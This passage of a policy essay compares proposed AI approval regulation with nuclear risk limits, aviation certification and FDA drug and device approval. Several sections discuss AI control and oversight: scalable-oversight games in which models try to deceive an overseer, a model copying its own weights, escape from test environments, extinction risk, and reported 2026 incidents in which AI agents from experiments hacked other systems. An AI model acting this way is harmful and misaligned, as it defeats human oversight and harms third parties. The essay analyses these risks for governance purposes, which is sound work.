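|---|---|---|
| NRC | Core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC | Large early release, per reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| ONR, upper level | Accidents killing 100 or more, per site | 1 in 100,000 |
| ONR, lower level | Accidents killing 100 or more, per site | 1 in 10 million |
| Russell | Meltdown | 1 in 10 million |

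Core damage is the closest equivalent to a meltdown in the table, and Russell's figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's figure for core damage. Russell's figure matches the lower British level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, but many meltdowns would kill far fewer. Inspectors also stop asking for further safety improvements at that level, which is well below the point at which a risk becomes intolerable.

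Russell's limits are yearly and the executives' estimates are totals, so comparing them requires a period, which Russell didn't give. If the danger is spread evenly over 20 years, a total risk of 10% means a yearly risk *p* where (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.9, which gives about 0.5%. A total of 25% gives about 1.4%. These are roughly 500,000 and 1.4 million times a limit of 1 in 100 million, so Russell's upper figure is about right. His lower figure of 100,000 would fit a 10% risk spread over a century. Against his stricter limit of 1 in a billion, the 20-year ratios would be 5 million and 14 million.

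Russell's conclusion changes little if the NRC's meltdown figure replaces his, although the ratio changes a great deal. If the tolerable chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year and extinction must be 10 to 100 times less likely, as Russell argues, the limit for extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. The executives' estimates would then be about 500 to 14,000 times too high.

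The argument does not need the limit for extinction, which is its most speculative part. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it is 0.5% to 1.4%. This is 50 to 140 times the level ONR considers unacceptable for a member of the public, and 5 to 14 times the level for a worker in a nuclear plant.

The weaker part of Russell's argument is the set of risk estimates he compares with the limit, which don't all describe extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reports that Hinton's 10% to 20% referred to extinction, but Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly". Inside an AI lab, according to the article, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Nobody calculated these figures from failure rates, as a reactor designer would. Even if the true risk were a thousand times lower than 10%, though,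 the yearly risk would still be about 500 times Russell's looser limit.

The estimates also cover everything AI might do over the coming years, whereas Russell's conclusion was about "our AI systems". He told Whitworth in the same interview that he doubted chatbots based on large language models would lead to AI that matches the human mind. A regulator deciding whether to allow one model would need to know the risk from that model, which could account for almost none of the 10% or nearly all of it.

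### If the danger comes all at once

The risk might be concentrated in a few decisions, such as the first training run that produces a system able to outwit its developers, rather than spread over 20 years. It would then be close to zero in most years and 10% to 25% in the year of that decision, which is 10 to 25 million times a limit of 1 in 100 million.

Averaging would also make it easy for developers to look safer, since a 10% risk is about five times smaller per year when spread over a century than over 20 years. Nuclear regulators have faced this problem. NRC (1998) noted that its health goals are annual averages, although the risk can be substantially higher for a short time, such as when operators have partly drained the cooling system of a shut-down reactor. Under ONR's draft, an operator can't justify a temporarily higher risk solely by averaging it over a longer period.

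A danger humanity faces only once arguably deserves a looser limit than one that recurs every year. An annual risk of 1 in 100 million adds up to about 1 in 100,000 over a thousand years. If society would accept that total spread over time, it might also accept it all at once, but a 10% risk is still 10,000 times higher.

A limit for AI would probably have to apply to each major decision, such as a training run or a release, and somebody would have to divide the total among them. The NRC can set its figures per reactor because a meltdown in Ohio doesn't use up a Texas plant's safety margin. Extinction can happen only once, so every developer in the world would share one allowance. If ten developers each ran a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, the combined risk would be 1 in 10 million. British nuclear operators divide risk on a smaller scale by giving each facility a quota of its site's total,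 which they can do because one company usually controls the whole site.

### Tegmark and the Compton calculation

In May 2025 Tegmark proposed that companies building superintelligent AI should have to calculate the probability of losing control of it. He called this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the American atomic bomb project. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Tegmark thought AI companies owed the public a similar calculation rather than a feeling of confidence. He also hoped that if several companies got similar figures, governments would find it easier to agree on international safety rules.

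Tegmark's own estimate of the chance of losing control was about 90%. It drew on experiments in which language models played games where one side tried to deceive or get past an overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, used these games to study how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. It rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often oversight would work as the gap widened. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the stronger player takes about ten points out of every eleven, oversight succeeded in about 52% of cases in a debate game and in fewer than 14% in the other three games. Using these results to estimate a 90% chance of losing control of a real system takes many further assumptions, so the estimate is closer to an informed judgement than to the output of a reactor study. It does show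 what a company's calculation might look like, and a company that disagreed would have to say which assumption it rejected.

Compton is also the clearest example of someone applying a numerical limit to the chance of ending the world. He told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been calculated at more than roughly three in a million, and that the result was slightly less. The Guardian's report on Tegmark's proposal gives the figure as one in three million. A three-in-a-million risk from a single test equals the total risk over 300 years at Russell's looser limit. Tegmark's estimate is about 300,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

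### Two decisions

Compton had to decide how much risk to accept and whether the test stayed within that limit. Physics could help only with the second decision. Any numerical limit requires both decisions, but Tegmark's proposal covers only the second. A company could publish a Compton constant of 5% and carry on, because nobody has set the figure at which it must stop.

The NRC's advisory committee regarded the first decision as mainly social and political. Its 1980 proposal compared nuclear power with the risks society already tolerated from coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee suggested a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power, with a goal of fewer than two. It also gave some extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Six years later,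 its members still disagreed about whether nuclear power should be safer than its competitors or about as safe.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the coal plant for comparison, but the NRC's other method, the 0.1% rule, can be applied to it. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) argues from the long survival of early humans that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000. One-thousandth of that is about 1 in 870 million, close to Russell's stricter limit. Russell gave no derivation for his range, and this calculation makes it look less arbitrary. However, the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, and someone who expects AI to prevent other catastrophes could reasonably accept a higher figure.

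Russell has since urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk themselves for each type of consequence. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he did so at a summit in New Delhi. His proposal resembles Farmer's 1967 idea and the British targets that allow small radiation doses more often than large ones. A government could set these levels for AI today, before anyone knows how to test whether a model meets them.

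AI companies tend to make both decisions at once. Most use capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these capture whether a harm is possible, but not how likely it is. A company that picks such a threshold has accepted some amount of risk, but outsiders can't tell how much. Many companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. If each release is only slightly riskier than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. In British nuclear regulation, ONR guards against this by expecting a new reactor design to be at least as safe as comparable plants elsewhere and also to meet the fixed upper limits.

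Nuclear regulators can treat their numbers as guides because they have other safeguards. A reactor that meets every target must still satisfy detailed rules on design, construction and operation, and if an estimate turns out to be too optimistic, the containment building still offers protection. Frontier AI has few established engineering rules of this kind, so an AI regulator that adopted a numerical limit would have to rely far more on the estimate than the NRC or ONR does.

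## Aviation regulation: certification, incident reports and accident investigation

A regulator certifies an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers. Once it is in service, airlines, crews and manufacturers report what goes wrong, and independent investigators study the accidents. Russell's comparison between AI and aviation is mostly about certification, but reporting and investigation would be much easier to copy.

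### Certifying a design

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The type certificate covers only the design, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate.

For onboard systems such as the flight controls, the manufacturer has to work out how each system could fail and rank every failure by its effect on the aircraft. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on how to comply, sets out the ranks:

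| Rank | Effect | Highest average frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
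| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure is derived from a target for all of an aircraft's systems together, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. The target was based on past accident rates. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them.

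The overall objective is less strict than "one in a billion" suggests. An airliner that just met that objective and flew 3,000 hours a year would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of such an accident each year, which is three times the NRC's figure for core damage in a reactor.

A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so flight tests can't show that a design meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The manufacturer has to rely on analysis instead. Designers must first assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. (The FAA makes a few exceptions, for example where a failure is extremely implausible physically.) Airliners therefore have backups for their critical parts, and designers keep the backups apart so that one fire or burst pipe can't disable them all.

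Probability comes in when several things fail together. Suppose that a main valve fails once in a million flight hours. Its backup can jam without anyone noticing, but mechanics inspect it often enough that it is jammed only 1/1,000 of the time. The chance of losing both is

0.000001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or 1 in a billion per flight hour.

If the mechanics inspected the backup a tenth as often, it would be jammed about ten times as much of the time, and the design would miss the target even though neither valve had become less reliable. Certification can therefore require maintenance as well.

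The FAA doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, and in some areas it doesn't ask for one. It considers it unfeasible to estimate how often crews or mechanics make mistakes, so the manufacturer has to show that a crew would notice a warning and have time to act on it. The agency exempts evacuation equipment from the numerical rules because evacuations depend on too many factors for anyone to assign them a probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

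Backups also give little protection against a mistake in the design, since three computers running the same faulty program will all make the same error. Testing can cover every possible state of a simple system, but a complex one has too many. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on what it calls development assurance, which means controlling the design process. Engineers write down everything the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The worse the consequences of an error, the more rigorous the process must be.

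The main standard for aviation software is DO-178. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes certifying AI on the aviation model, reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it excludes crashes caused by software that did exactly what its requirements specified when the requirements themselves were wrong, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

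### Reports from crews and manufacturers

US rules require manufacturers to tell the FAA about certain dangerous defects within 24 hours of confirming them. Airlines must also report many mechanical problems. If a fault could affect other aircraft of the same type, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair them.

Crews' own mistakes are harder to learn about, because a pilot who admits one may lose a licence or a job. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there six weeks earlier. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

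Two years later the FAA introduced a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, since NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names from the reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can't make rules or fine anyone, and US law prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. Its independence matters because the FAA's decisions, including certifying the aircraft, may have contributed to an accident.

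### One crash and its consequences

In September 1994 USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB took four and a half years to conclude that a valve had jammed and the rudder had most likely moved the opposite way to the pilots' command. Two other 737 flights helped it reach this conclusion. One had crashed in Colorado in 1991, and the board had not found the cause. The crew of the other regained control after a similar problem in 1996 and could describe what had happened.

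The FAA began ordering changes to the valves before the investigation ended. In 2002 it gave airlines six years to install a redesigned rudder control system in every US-registered 737.

Changing the standard for future designs took much longer. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that new airliners have a reliable backup for the rudder's controls and be able to land safely with a flight control jammed in any position, unless such a jam was extremely improbable. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect 25 years later, addressed both recommendations. It also covered hidden failures like the jammed backup valve described above. The FAA acknowledged that its existing regulations had not prevented the certification of an airliner in which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. Europe's regulator had adopted similar criteria in 2020.

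Aviation rules change in response to accidents, but not as automatically as Amodei wanted AI rules to, and a delay of 25 years would make a rule about AI models useless. Orders to repair existing aircraft are a better precedent. A company that runs a model on its own servers could carry out a similar order in days, whereas airlines needed years to refit their 737s.

### Russell's giant birds

Russell told the same hearing that "analytic predictability", the ability to work out from a system's design how it will behave, is as essential for safe AI as for an aircraft's autopilot, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In his written testimony, he said that AI used to resemble aeronautics because researchers built systems from components they understood and could usually predict whether a change would improve them. This changed with deep learning, which trains a huge network by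 making vast numbers of small adjustments.

In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he turned the point into a fable in which the early aviation industry abandoned the Wright brothers' machine and bred larger and larger birds. Once the birds' wingspans reached 150 or 200 feet, they could carry passengers, and the breeders asked the FAA to certify them. The FAA refused because in all the tests the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. It told the breeders to come back when they could prove that the birds were safe with very high probability. The breeders lobbied Congress instead and got rid of the regulations.

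Russell retold the story in January 2026. In the version summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), the companies say they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work, and they disclaim liability.

Russell aims the fable at AI companies that object to any rule requiring them to make confident statements about safety, saying they couldn't comply. He answers that they can't comply because of the technology they chose, and that this is their problem rather than humanity's. This is a good reply, because an applicant's inability to meet a standard doesn't show that the standard is unreasonable.

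But the fable makes the regulator's decision look easier than it would be. The breeders' rivals had a working aeroplane, whereas Russell said in the same talk that the AI designs he favours are still some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini. Refusing to certify language models would leave people with little or nothing to use in their place for an unknown number of years. The birds also fail every test, whereas language models pass many of theirs and the dispute is about rare or future failures that the tests might miss.

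Aviation also relies on pilots, although nobody can specify the inner workings of a human being. Regulators license and retrain pilots, check their health and put two in the cockpit. This is a more encouraging precedent for AI than the birds, but it is limited because copies of a model share the same faults, whereas two pilots are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

Russell would start with red lines, a list of obviously unsafe behaviours much like the one he gave the senators. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems won't cross them, and he suggested a detector for violations as a backup. He doesn't ask developers to prove that a system is safe in general, because he considers safety too vague and context-dependent to define. His limits would vary enormously between harms. According to Stellar Moments, a system might be allowed to impersonate a human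 once a month, while the risk of extinction would have to stay under the yearly limit he derived from nuclear power.

This is close to the FAA's table, with red lines in place of catastrophic failures. As with a nuclear-style limit, nobody has trustworthy failure rates for a large language model to put into the calculation, and long tests wouldn't supply them. The standard endurance test for aircraft engines in US rules lasts 150 hours, and manufacturers have to supply a great deal of other evidence. According to the same write-up, Russell claimed that an engine must run for 80,000 hours without failure before certification, which would take nine years.

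### Neural networks in the cockpit

Aviation regulators face a version of Russell's problem because some companies want to put neural networks into aircraft and control towers. The regulators have been very cautious. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 55* reports that AI isn't used for any safety-critical aviation task anywhere in the world, largely because authorities and air traffic controllers distrust a technology whose inner workings they can't see.

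Neural networks fit badly into development assurance. Under DO-178, engineers trace software back to written requirements, but a network gets its behaviour from training data, and no requirement corresponds to any one of its millions of numerical settings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by extending development assurance to "learning assurance", which also requires applicants to justify their choice of data and control the training process. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and a revised one in 2023. Both distinguish systems that assist a person, work in a team with a person, or act largely on their own. EASA began with the first two groups, and in November 2025 it published detailed draft guidance for consultation.

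The FAA's 2024 roadmap also proposes moving gradually, starting with less critical uses to gain experience. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, because a certificate for a design means much less if the design keeps changing.

Both agencies have kept the existing safety standard and restricted what the technology may do, much as Russell's imaginary FAA did. This supports his view that a regulator can refuse to lower its standard for an opaque technology. But frontier models seem unlikely to be certified like aircraft soon, because the regulators with the most experience of certification have not yet found a way to certify much smaller networks for critical tasks.

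Researchers have mathematically proved safety properties of an experimental neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions, but networks of that kind have only about 300 neurons, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit for such proofs at a few thousand. They propose a statistical method instead. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. A testing tool, which doesn't need access to the inside of the network, would then make small random changes to the inputs, record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer, and use these scores to estimate how often the network would fail. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact calculation took hours.

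The estimate depends on the scores following a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always do this, for example when language models are faced with random typing errors. The method also treats failures as accidents, as aviation's calculations do, but people deliberately search for inputs that make AI models misbehave. A model that fails on one random input in a billion could fail every time for an attacker who has found that input.

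### Which parts could transfer

Reporting avoids most of these problems because a company can report what a model did without knowing why. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei and Russell joined Bengio in supporting mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Amodei didn't think the requirement would hold back innovation, and said that Anthropic was already testing a way to share findings about biological risks with other AI companies. Such sharing would address the failure that kept United's warning from reaching other airlines. Russell added that regulators would need incident reports before they could order a recall.

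Some of this is now law. Under California's 2025 law, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for a first report. Developers have five days if a model copies its own weights out of their control.

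These rules resemble aviation's mandatory defect reports more than its confidential reporting system. California protects whistleblowers, but that mainly helps employees who want to expose what their company is doing. NASA's system also protects people who report their own mistakes. An engineer who accidentally gave a model internet access would need that kind of protection.

Neither the California law nor the EU code creates an accident investigator separate from the regulator. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules. California comes closer to aviation's arrangement, because its emergency services office collects reports and its attorney general seeks penalties. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a separate investigator in 2016, a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB.

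AI investigators would have a big advantage over the NTSB, which can't crash the same aircraft again: they could run the same model thousands of times in the same situation, changing one detail at a time. To do this, they would need the exact version of the model and a record of what it had been doing, so developers would have to preserve both, much as airliners carry flight recorders. Investigators might still never find the equivalent of the jammed valve, but they could establish which safeguards had failed, whether staff had ignored warnings, and whether other companies' models behaved the same way. Those findings would often be enough to justify a new rule.

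Certification as a whole doesn't transfer yet, but some of its principles do. An AI regulator could adopt the ban on catastrophic single failures without estimating any probabilities. The developer would have to assume that its model will at some point try to do something dangerous, and then show that the other safeguards would stop it. In its treatment of evacuation equipment, the FAA requires specific protections where it considers a numerical limit meaningless, and an AI regulator could require an off switch or an isolated test environment on the same basis. It would have more trouble adopting the step that comes before these in aviation, in which the manufacturer lists each system's purpose and what would happen if it failed.

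## The objection that a general-purpose model is not a definable product

A drug company tells the FDA which disease its drug treats, and an aircraft manufacturer tells the FAA what each onboard system does. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make an equivalent statement, because customers decide what the model is for. One customer may use it to plan lessons and another to write software that steals passwords. The harm depends on who uses the model, what they ask for and what they connect it to, none of which a regulator can see by looking at the model alone.

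Better drafting wouldn't solve the problem, because approval relies on testing a sample and assuming that what people use later will behave the same way. That assumption is reasonable for pills, which don't change and which most patients take for the same disease at the same dose. If a model and its uses both keep changing, even excellent test results are weak evidence about the product people end up using.

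### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety is mostly not a property of the model itself. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious content is in the file, which the model isn't given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Biology raises the same difficulty, since most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work.

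They conclude that testers should find out what a model newly enables attackers to do, rather than whether someone could misuse it, since someone always could. The findings would help other people strengthen defences such as email scanners. A regulator could also use them, but not to sort models into safe and unsafe.

The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents. It therefore does little to answer Bengio and Russell, whose worst fear is a system that pursues a harmful goal by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. The phishing example is now dated because it assumes that a person asks the model for an email and does the rest. An AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with little supervision) could run the whole attack,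 including building the malicious file. It would then have most of the context that the model in the example lacks, although a careful attacker could divide the work among several models.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they don't consider work on models useless. But Cullen's point matters for approval, because a regulator has a reason to test models if even some of the serious dangers can be found in them.

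Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's language models, takes a similar view. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that governments should regulate how people use models but not how developers build them. He thinks nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen, so a developer could meet a safety requirement only by keeping the model to itself and selling a restricted service. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else. Howard would still make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before some of those connections are made.

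In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguished releasing a model (giving others its weights) from deploying it (running it in a system that affects something). He argued that only deployment does harm directly, and that the same rules should apply to deployment inside and outside the developer's company.

More recent statements from all three are broader. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from turning them into products and getting people to adopt them, and argues that adoption is slow where safety is critical. They restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) and plan to publish a book in 2027. If they are right, governments have time to write rules for each use in turn. In a June 2026 thread quoted by the software developer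 Simon Willison (2026), Howard wrote that he would rather open up AI's ability to improve itself than slow it down. He added that a leading lab that wants to slow it should stop using its own best model for frontier research, which would also be a rule about use.

### The conditions behind drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell approach the problem from the other end, by asking what has to be true of an industry before approval regulation can work there. They find six conditions in the drug industry:

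| Condition | How the drug industry meets it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law defines a new drug largely by its molecule |
| Identifiable firms | Trials are expensive and patents need an owner, so regulators know who is developing what |
| Tests that measure risk | Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it does |
| Visible testing | Companies need FDA permission for trials, and hospitals, funders and statisticians take part in them |
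| Visible development | Insurers pay for listed products from recognised providers, so a secret drug is hard to sell |
| A manageable industry | The firms are few enough to watch, and doctors enforce professional standards |

They group their findings for frontier AI under scope, observability and enforceability.

An approval system has to define what the regulator approves and whom it deals with. There is no clear measure of which models are risky enough to need approval, and critics have found existing legal definitions both too broad and too narrow. A customer can also fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further on new data, or add scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it plan and use tools. Either change can alter the risk without clearly creating a new product in law. Such modifications also make monitoring less effective. Thousands of patients with the same hip implant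 provide evidence about that implant, but thousands of reports about differently modified models may not provide good evidence about any of them.

The firms are easier to identify, at least for now. The companies that create frontier models are well known, and the rising cost of training may keep their number small, although more efficient methods could let many others build such models. But a different company often builds the product that uses the model, and it may choose the safeguards while knowing much less about the model than its developer does.

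Observability is the regulator's ability to find out what it needs to know. This is difficult partly because it involves measuring harms that nobody has seen yet, and partly because the regulator may lack access. Even a regulator with good tests might not know that a model exists, might see only some of the developer's results, or might approve one version without seeing a modified one. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US regulators collect hundreds or thousands of figures on each institution every quarter and government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners. AI developers publish incomplete documentation, have commercial reasons to withhold information, and may never write up some of their internal tests.

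A firm might also avoid the regulator, which would make the rules hard to enforce. Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that the companies renting out the computers could notice them. Avoidance would be easier if many small laboratories could build frontier models, or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They are also concerned that the product is hard to define, but they don't consider this as serious.

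Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that their argument is not an "impossibility result". The conditions for approval regulation may not hold yet, but they could develop as policy and the industry change. The history of drug regulation supports this, because the law helped create the conditions that approval depends on. "Investigational New Drug", for example, is a legal category. An AI law could likewise define what counts as a version of a model and require developers to register each one. An earlier draft by Carpenter, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested that policies may be easier to reverse in AI than elsewhere, which would let a government try out parts of the approach. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning works badly if an early failure is catastrophic.

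### One approved model, a month later

Suppose a regulator approves a model for office work, such as drafting letters and answering customers' questions. An insurance company fine-tunes it on past claims, then connects it to the company's email and payment systems so it can settle small claims by itself. A month after the approval, the developer replaces the underlying model with an improved version. Which of these changes would require the insurer or the developer to get a new approval?

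Fine-tuning can change a model's answers substantially, even though it takes a tiny fraction of the computation that went into the original model. Howard describes a case in which developers fine-tuned Qwen 2, a Chinese model, for about 0.03% of its original training time. Before the change, the model's output called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Afterward, it described the camps and the harsh conditions in them. The sponsor of SB 1047, a bill California was then considering, proposed that a model's original developer should stop being liable once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original computation. The change to Qwen 2 was about 800 times smaller than that threshold. A similar threshold for requiring new approval would miss important changes.

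Requiring approval for every change would catch them, but there would soon be too many approvals to manage. If 1,000 companies each had a fine-tuned version and the developer updated the underlying model every month, the regulator would have to review 12,000 new combinations a year. By comparison, the FDA lets roughly 3,800 medical devices onto the market each year.

The payment system is the clearest case for a new approval, because the regulator had considered only what the model might write and the insurer now wants it to move money. The monthly update is a harder case, because the developer knows what it has changed but not how the change will affect each customer's version.

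Under the 510(k) route in US medical device law, a company can sell a device, usually without a clinical trial, if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that are as safe and don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, or 96%, came through this route. By Kim's figures, the share for medical devices in general is nearly 80%.

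The equivalence test assumes that similar designs behave similarly, which Kim argues is false for AI. When researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, several times, changing only the random starting values in its final layer, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Small differences can also accumulate, because a device cleared through the 510(k) route can serve as the comparison for the next one. The chain of comparisons for WRDensity, an AI product for interpreting images of breast density, runs back through non-AI products to at least 1991.

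Kim also cites a 2022 review of AI systems for reading medical images. Of the 86 systems, 70 did worse on images from outside their developers' own data. The drop was 5% or less in about half the systems, but more than 20% in a few. The review shows how much a developer's results can differ from later performance, even for a narrow product with one intended use, though it doesn't show that devices on the FDA's list harm patients.

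The equivalence test would be even weaker for a general-purpose model. If the intended use is whatever the customer wants, every successor has the same intended use. A shared design is weak evidence that two models will behave alike. The regulator could then only ask whether a change raises different questions of safety, as the insurer's payment connection clearly does.

A workable rule might start with an approval that specifies which tools customers may connect and what kinds of fine-tuning they may do. The insurer would rerun a fixed set of tests after fine-tuning and would need a new approval for the payment system. The developer would rerun the tests after each monthly update and apply for a new approval if the results fell outside a range agreed in advance. It would compare the results with those of the version the regulator originally approved, not last month's, so that small changes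 would not accumulate as they can across a chain of 510(k) clearances. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices agree on a plan for future changes in advance.

Such a rule would limit the number of reviews, but it depends on tests that detect the changes that matter. Like approvals that expire, it would do little about models whose weights are public.

### Harm before release

Hinton noted that a model can be dangerous as soon as its developer runs it for testing. Carpenter and Ezell add the risk of theft. Nobody is likely to seize a shelved drug and repurpose it, but a thief who copies a model's weights has a working product. The developer can also use a model internally long before offering it to customers. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, warned that an advanced system might escape its test environment through the internet or by manipulating staff.

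Events in 2026 made this much less speculative. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how swarms of AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes cyberattacks that summer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. All of these attacks resulted from AI companies' experiments with unreleased models. According to a report that MacCarthy and Beier cite, the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. That number doesn't show how serious most of the incidents were, but a regulator whose only role was to approve releases would not have prevented any of the attacks.

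These attacks count against Howard's 2023 argument that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. They support his 2024 definition of deployment, under which connecting an unreleased model to outside systems for a test is an internal deployment that he would regulate like any other. Anyone who applies that definition consistently will want rules for experiments inside AI companies, as MacCarthy and Beier do. The remaining disagreement is whether a company should need permission before such an experiment or face penalties if it goes wrong.

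Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei has proposed a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build the next AI, and that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of it. Such a limit would apply before release and would restrict what a company does with its own model, even if the company never sells it.

### What a regulator could approve instead

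If models change too much to approve, a regulator could assess the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers and not particular models or uses. One way to do this would be to license developers, as Altman suggested in 2023, much as governments license the kitchen that makes Russell's sandwiches. A company stays the same when it updates its model, and inspectors could examine its security and internal experiments long before a release. This probably deals with the problem of definition better than any other reply. But a well-run company is more likely than a well-run kitchen to make something dangerous without realising it, so the regulator would still need evidence about particular models. A licence for the developer also wouldn't cover the insurer that connected its model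 to a payment system.

A regulator could also require approval for training runs. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, suggests licensing runs above a certain amount of computation and requiring a risk assessment for access to the most powerful chips. Developers would then need permission before there was a model to steal or misuse, but the regulator would have no model to test. The FDA has a similar problem before a drug's first human trial, when it relies on laboratory and animal results. An AI regulator could ask for results from smaller models and the developer's previous model, along with a plan for containing the new one. This would work only where abilities grew predictably with scale.

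Thresholds like this also limit regulation to the largest models. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers chose the usual figure, 10²⁶ computing operations, rather arbitrarily. Howard adds that small and simple systems have also done serious harm, such as Robodebt, an automated Australian welfare scheme that wrongly penalised many people. That is a good argument for having other rules as well, but it is less relevant to the catastrophes that worry Russell and Bengio, which they associate with the most capable systems. A threshold would keep the number of cases manageable, as Carpenter and Ezell's conditions require, but the regulator would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computation.

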